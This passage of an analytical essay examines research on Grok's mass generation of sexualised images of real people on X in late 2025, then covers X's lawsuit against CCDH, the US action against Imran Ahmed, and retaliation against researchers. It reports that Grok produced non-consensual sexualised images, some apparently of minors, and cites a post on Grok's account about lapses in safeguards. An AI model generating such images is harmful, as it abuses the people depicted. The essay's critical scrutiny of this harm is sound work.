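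Some of the other figures are harder to reconcile. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an estimated peak of 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. But CCDH's total averages about 11,400 sexualised images an hour over the 11 days, and the lower New York Times estimate averages about 8,300. A peak can't be lower than the average, so the 6,700 figure must come from before the real peak or count something narrower. Indicator reported a far lower estimate from the detection company Copyleaks, of about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called that estimate conservative, and it covered only the images the company had observed.

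Daffalla and colleagues also date the episode to December 2026, seven months after their paper appeared. They evidently meant December 2025.

The New York Times compared the number of images on X with one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison conveys the scale, but it is between videos and still images, some of which show people in swimwear. It also leaves out nudify services, whose customers mostly receive their pictures in private.

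By September 2026, CCDH was describing its result less carefully. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) quotes the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as saying that its research "found that Grok generated three million sexualized images in just 11 days", without the earlier qualifier "estimated". CCDH has more reason than most groups to keep that word, because its critics accuse it of distorting evidence.

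### What drove the rise

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared Grok's pictures of Musk in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

Usage had probably begun to climb before that. CCDH's results imply about 4.62 million images from 29 December to 8 January. If that figure is comparable with the New York Times total, which starts two days later, Grok posted between 120,000 and 220,000 images on 29 and 30 December. Two average days in the period before Musk's posts would have produced about 70,000. The picture-editing feature was new, as Fatimah (2026) noted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, and that may explain the early rise.

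Fatimah's article, which drew on two international news agencies, appeared on 3 January. Coverage on that scale came too late to start the rise, but it may have kept it going. The pictures may have done the same, since everyone who saw one under a post also saw how to ask for another. Musk's posts are the most likely cause of the sudden jump because of their timing and his huge audience. To separate these causes, researchers would need hourly counts to compare with the times of Musk's posts and the main articles, and a way to tell how new users had heard of the feature.

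On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's account to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply even though the story was still in the news. About a week later X said it would stop anyone from using the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Futurism reported that X also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Cutting off access therefore reduced the abuse despite heavy publicity, which restraint by reporters could not have done.

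The publicity probably helped cause those limits, but governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had also begun investigations by the time the New York Times published its estimate. X has not said what persuaded it, so outsiders can't tell how much each kind of pressure contributed.

X's public statements put much of the responsibility on users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. News outlets quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards". That account publishes text written by the chatbot, so the post isn't necessarily an admission by the company. Reporters should attribute to X only what its staff have said.

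### X's lawsuit over earlier research

X had been in court against CCDH for more than two years when the Grok images appeared. In July 2023 it sued over studies that reported more antisemitic and anti-Muslim hate speech on the platform after Musk bought it. According to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, X accused CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, improperly accessing data, and selectively picking posts to make the platform look overwhelmed with harmful content.

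A federal judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (2024) on 25 March 2024. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". In a passage quoted by YubaNet, he also wrote that X had "carefully avoided saying" that the publications were defamatory.

CCDH had scraped posts, meaning it used software to collect them automatically, and part of X's case was that this broke the platform's terms of service. The Knight First Amendment Institute and three civil liberties groups told the court that companies should not be able to use such contract claims to punish criticism. These claims appeal to companies that want to avoid arguing over whether research is true, because an accurate study can still rely on data that the platform forbade anyone to collect.

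X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges appeared sceptical at the hearing. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court does not seem to have ruled yet, and judges sometimes rule against the side their questions seem to favour. Even if CCDH wins again, it will have spent more than three years defending its research.

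### The American government's case against Imran Ahmed

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials he held responsible for censoring Americans. The State Department later used the policy against people who were not officials, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in a lawsuit brought by an association of researchers.

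On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Two weeks later he found Ahmed deportable. Ahmed, a British citizen, lives in Washington as a permanent resident, and says his wife and child are American citizens. On 23 December Rubio announced action against five people:

- Ahmed, for CCDH's research and for its campaigns to make advertisers and platforms act on it;
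- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had written to Musk in 2024 to warn of penalties if X did not curb illegal content;
- Clare Melford, whose organisation rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse get content removed.

Rubio accused all five of leading organised efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress" views they opposed. CCDH does press platforms to remove content and advertisers to leave them, so it is not a neutral observer. That is a good reason to check its definitions and samples, as with a company's threat report. But deporting its chief executive would not show whether any of its figures were wrong.

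Neither X's lawsuit nor Rubio's decision can have been a response to the Grok study. Rubio found Ahmed deportable on 19 December, ten days before the start of the period that CCDH sampled and about a month before the New York Times reported its estimate. This is easy to miss in CCDH's statement of September 2026, where Ahmed mentions the Grok study soon after saying that he faces detention for his work. The government has continued to defend its decision since the study appeared, but nothing public shows that the study affected the case. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times's questions about the images.

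On Christmas Day 2025, a federal court in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining Ahmed. In July 2026, the District of Columbia court suspended the policy in the researchers' case, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising a point of view. The government had argued that Rubio's decision on Ahmed was individual and separate from the visa policy, but the judge was unconvinced because the department's own memos had tied the two together. The suspension is temporary, and the judge has not yet made a final decision in the case.

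Ahmed then lost his own lawsuit. Singh and Raymond (2026) report in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* that on 8 September Judge Loretta Preska found that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. She probably meant a July decision about a pro-Palestinian activist. Sundaram (2026) reported in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention* that the appeal court held in that case that such challenges belong in immigration court. Preska wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", and that Rubio had acted in the name of free expression "without a hint of irony". She kept the ban on detaining him in place for five business days so he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend the ban.

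Preska did not decide whether the government may deport someone for this kind of research. A headline saying Ahmed lost is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the judge approved of Rubio's reasons.

### Threats, deepfakes and refused data

Smaller publishers face threats too. Someone threatened to sue Indicator in the United Arab Emirates over its study of 85 nudify sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis published the study anyway and mentioned the threat in their introduction, but did not say there who had made it. Readers therefore can't tell whether it came from someone who profits from nudify sites or from a supplier with a genuine complaint about accuracy. Either way, such a threat is easy to send, while a tiny newsroom may have to find a lawyer in a country where none of its staff live.

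Other retaliation is personal. People have made sexual deepfakes of Nina Jankowicz, an American researcher who studies disinformation. In a passage that Indicator quotes, she wrote that the deeper purpose of such images is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women", especially those who speak out. Indicator does not say who made the images or whether a particular piece of her work provoked them, so the motive is her interpretation. It is reasonable, although some people who make such images of well-known women may simply want pornography. Members of the network that Microsoft sued doxed the company's lawyers. A woman who studies nudify tools can also be targeted with the tools themselves, which require only one photograph of her.

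A platform can also stop research before it produces findings, by refusing to share data. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, asked X for public data to help find accounts that promote nudify tools. European law requires very large platforms to give such data to researchers who meet certain conditions. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the company replied that AlgorithmWatch had not shown that its project concerned the risks covered by the law. That is hard to accept, because gender-based violence is one of those risks.

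X had used the same wording to reject many other requests, so the refusal looks like general practice rather than punishment for anything AlgorithmWatch had published. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and received no answer. Apple and Google gave it data from their app stores fairly readily, while Meta offered access under rules that made it difficult to report some of the abuse AlgorithmWatch might find. The European fine of December 2025 was partly for X's failure to give researchers public data.

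X's refusals and its lawsuit reinforce each other. A researcher who asks for data may get a standard rejection, and one who collects the same posts without permission may be sued. AlgorithmWatch's *Let's Stop Nudification Apps Together!* asks the public to send in examples instead. Volunteers can find tools that a search would miss, but they report what they happen to see, so their examples can't show how common the promotions are. CCDH could estimate a total for Grok only because it had a random sample.

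### How researchers protect themselves

People who study violent extremists have long had to prepare for possible retaliation by their subjects, and some of their precautions also suit research on AI misuse. Each has drawbacks, and none would have worked in all of these cases.

An institutional byline names the organisation instead of the individual authors. Harassers have no obvious individual to pursue, but the researchers lose public credit, which matters most to those early in their careers. Readers also find it harder to judge the authors' expertise or conflicts of interest. An organisation still needs someone to speak for it, and that person remains identifiable. Rubio acted against Ahmed for his role as head of CCDH, so removing names from its reports would not have protected him.

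Researchers can ask websites and data brokers to delete their home addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names. This makes doxing harder, but the details tend to reappear, so someone has to keep checking. Removing them does much less to prevent deepfakes, because few researchers, especially those who speak in public, can keep every photograph of themselves off the internet.

A lawyer who reads a report before publication can catch accusations that the evidence doesn't support. The CCDH case suggests that a lawyer should also review how the researchers plan to collect their data before they start. X did not sue for defamation, possibly because it could not show the studies were false, but its contract claim still kept the case in court for years. Legal review takes time and money and tends to make authors cautious. Some of that caution improves a report, but a small publisher may also drop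 a true and important claim because it can't afford to defend it.

Insurance can pay for a legal defence if the policy covers that kind of claim and the country where the plaintiff sues. A publisher that expects to name companies abroad needs to check this before it publishes, because an insurer is unlikely to cover a legal threat the publisher has already received. Ordinary publishing insurance also does not protect a researcher from losing the right to live in a country.

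Psychological support includes counselling, but researchers can also limit what they have to look at. When Daffalla and colleagues tested whether face-swapping apps would accept nude pictures, they avoided images of explicit sexual acts to protect the testers. In the Grok counts, software sorted most of the pictures, which spared people from viewing tens of thousands of them but made the results less certain. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand to confirm the general results, and separately went through the 2% that seemed to show people aged 18 or under. That second check was probably the most distressing part of the work, and it was also where a software error would have mattered most.

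### What researchers have given up

The researchers' lawsuit against Rubio provides some of the most detailed evidence of abandoned work. The plaintiff, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, has about 500 members in 47 countries. Its director and others described in sworn statements the work members had stopped doing since the government announced its policy.

Some members who are not American citizens narrowed their research, and some refused to put their names to the coalition's own report on the state of the field. Several asked the coalition to remove them from its website. Many stopped signing in at meetings and stopped keeping a record of their work as a group. One member limited their advocacy to behind-the-scenes work, and a British academic in the United States said she now censors her own writing and weighs each invitation to speak against the risk of detention. American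 citizens were affected too, because colleagues they depended on withdrew from shared projects.

To protect its members, the coalition diverted money and time from other work. It suspended its events in the United States and split its annual summit in two, with one gathering there and one abroad, so that nobody would have to cross the American border. The second gathering will cost tens of thousands of dollars that would otherwise have paid for staff. The coalition also postponed a series of data access workshops, which might have helped a group like AlgorithmWatch.

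The government dismissed these losses as members' own choices and "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning fear that rests only on the members' word. The judge considered the fear reasonable because Rubio had already acted against the heads of two member organisations and had warned others doing the same work to "reverse course". This is persuasive evidence that the policy changed behaviour, but it doesn't show how many people changed theirs, because the coalition chose its witnesses to support its case and the ruling doesn't count the members who withdrew.

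A survey could measure how common harassment is and how often researchers give up a project because of it. It would have to include people who have left the field, or it would miss those whom harassment drove out. It would also have to cover online abuse, lawsuits and government action separately, because different precautions work against each.

Retaliation can also shut down whole institutions, so an institutional byline offers little protection when the institution is the target. In 2023 a House of Representatives subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The programme lost its funding and leaders and wound down under pressure from the inquiry, demands for documents and private lawsuits.
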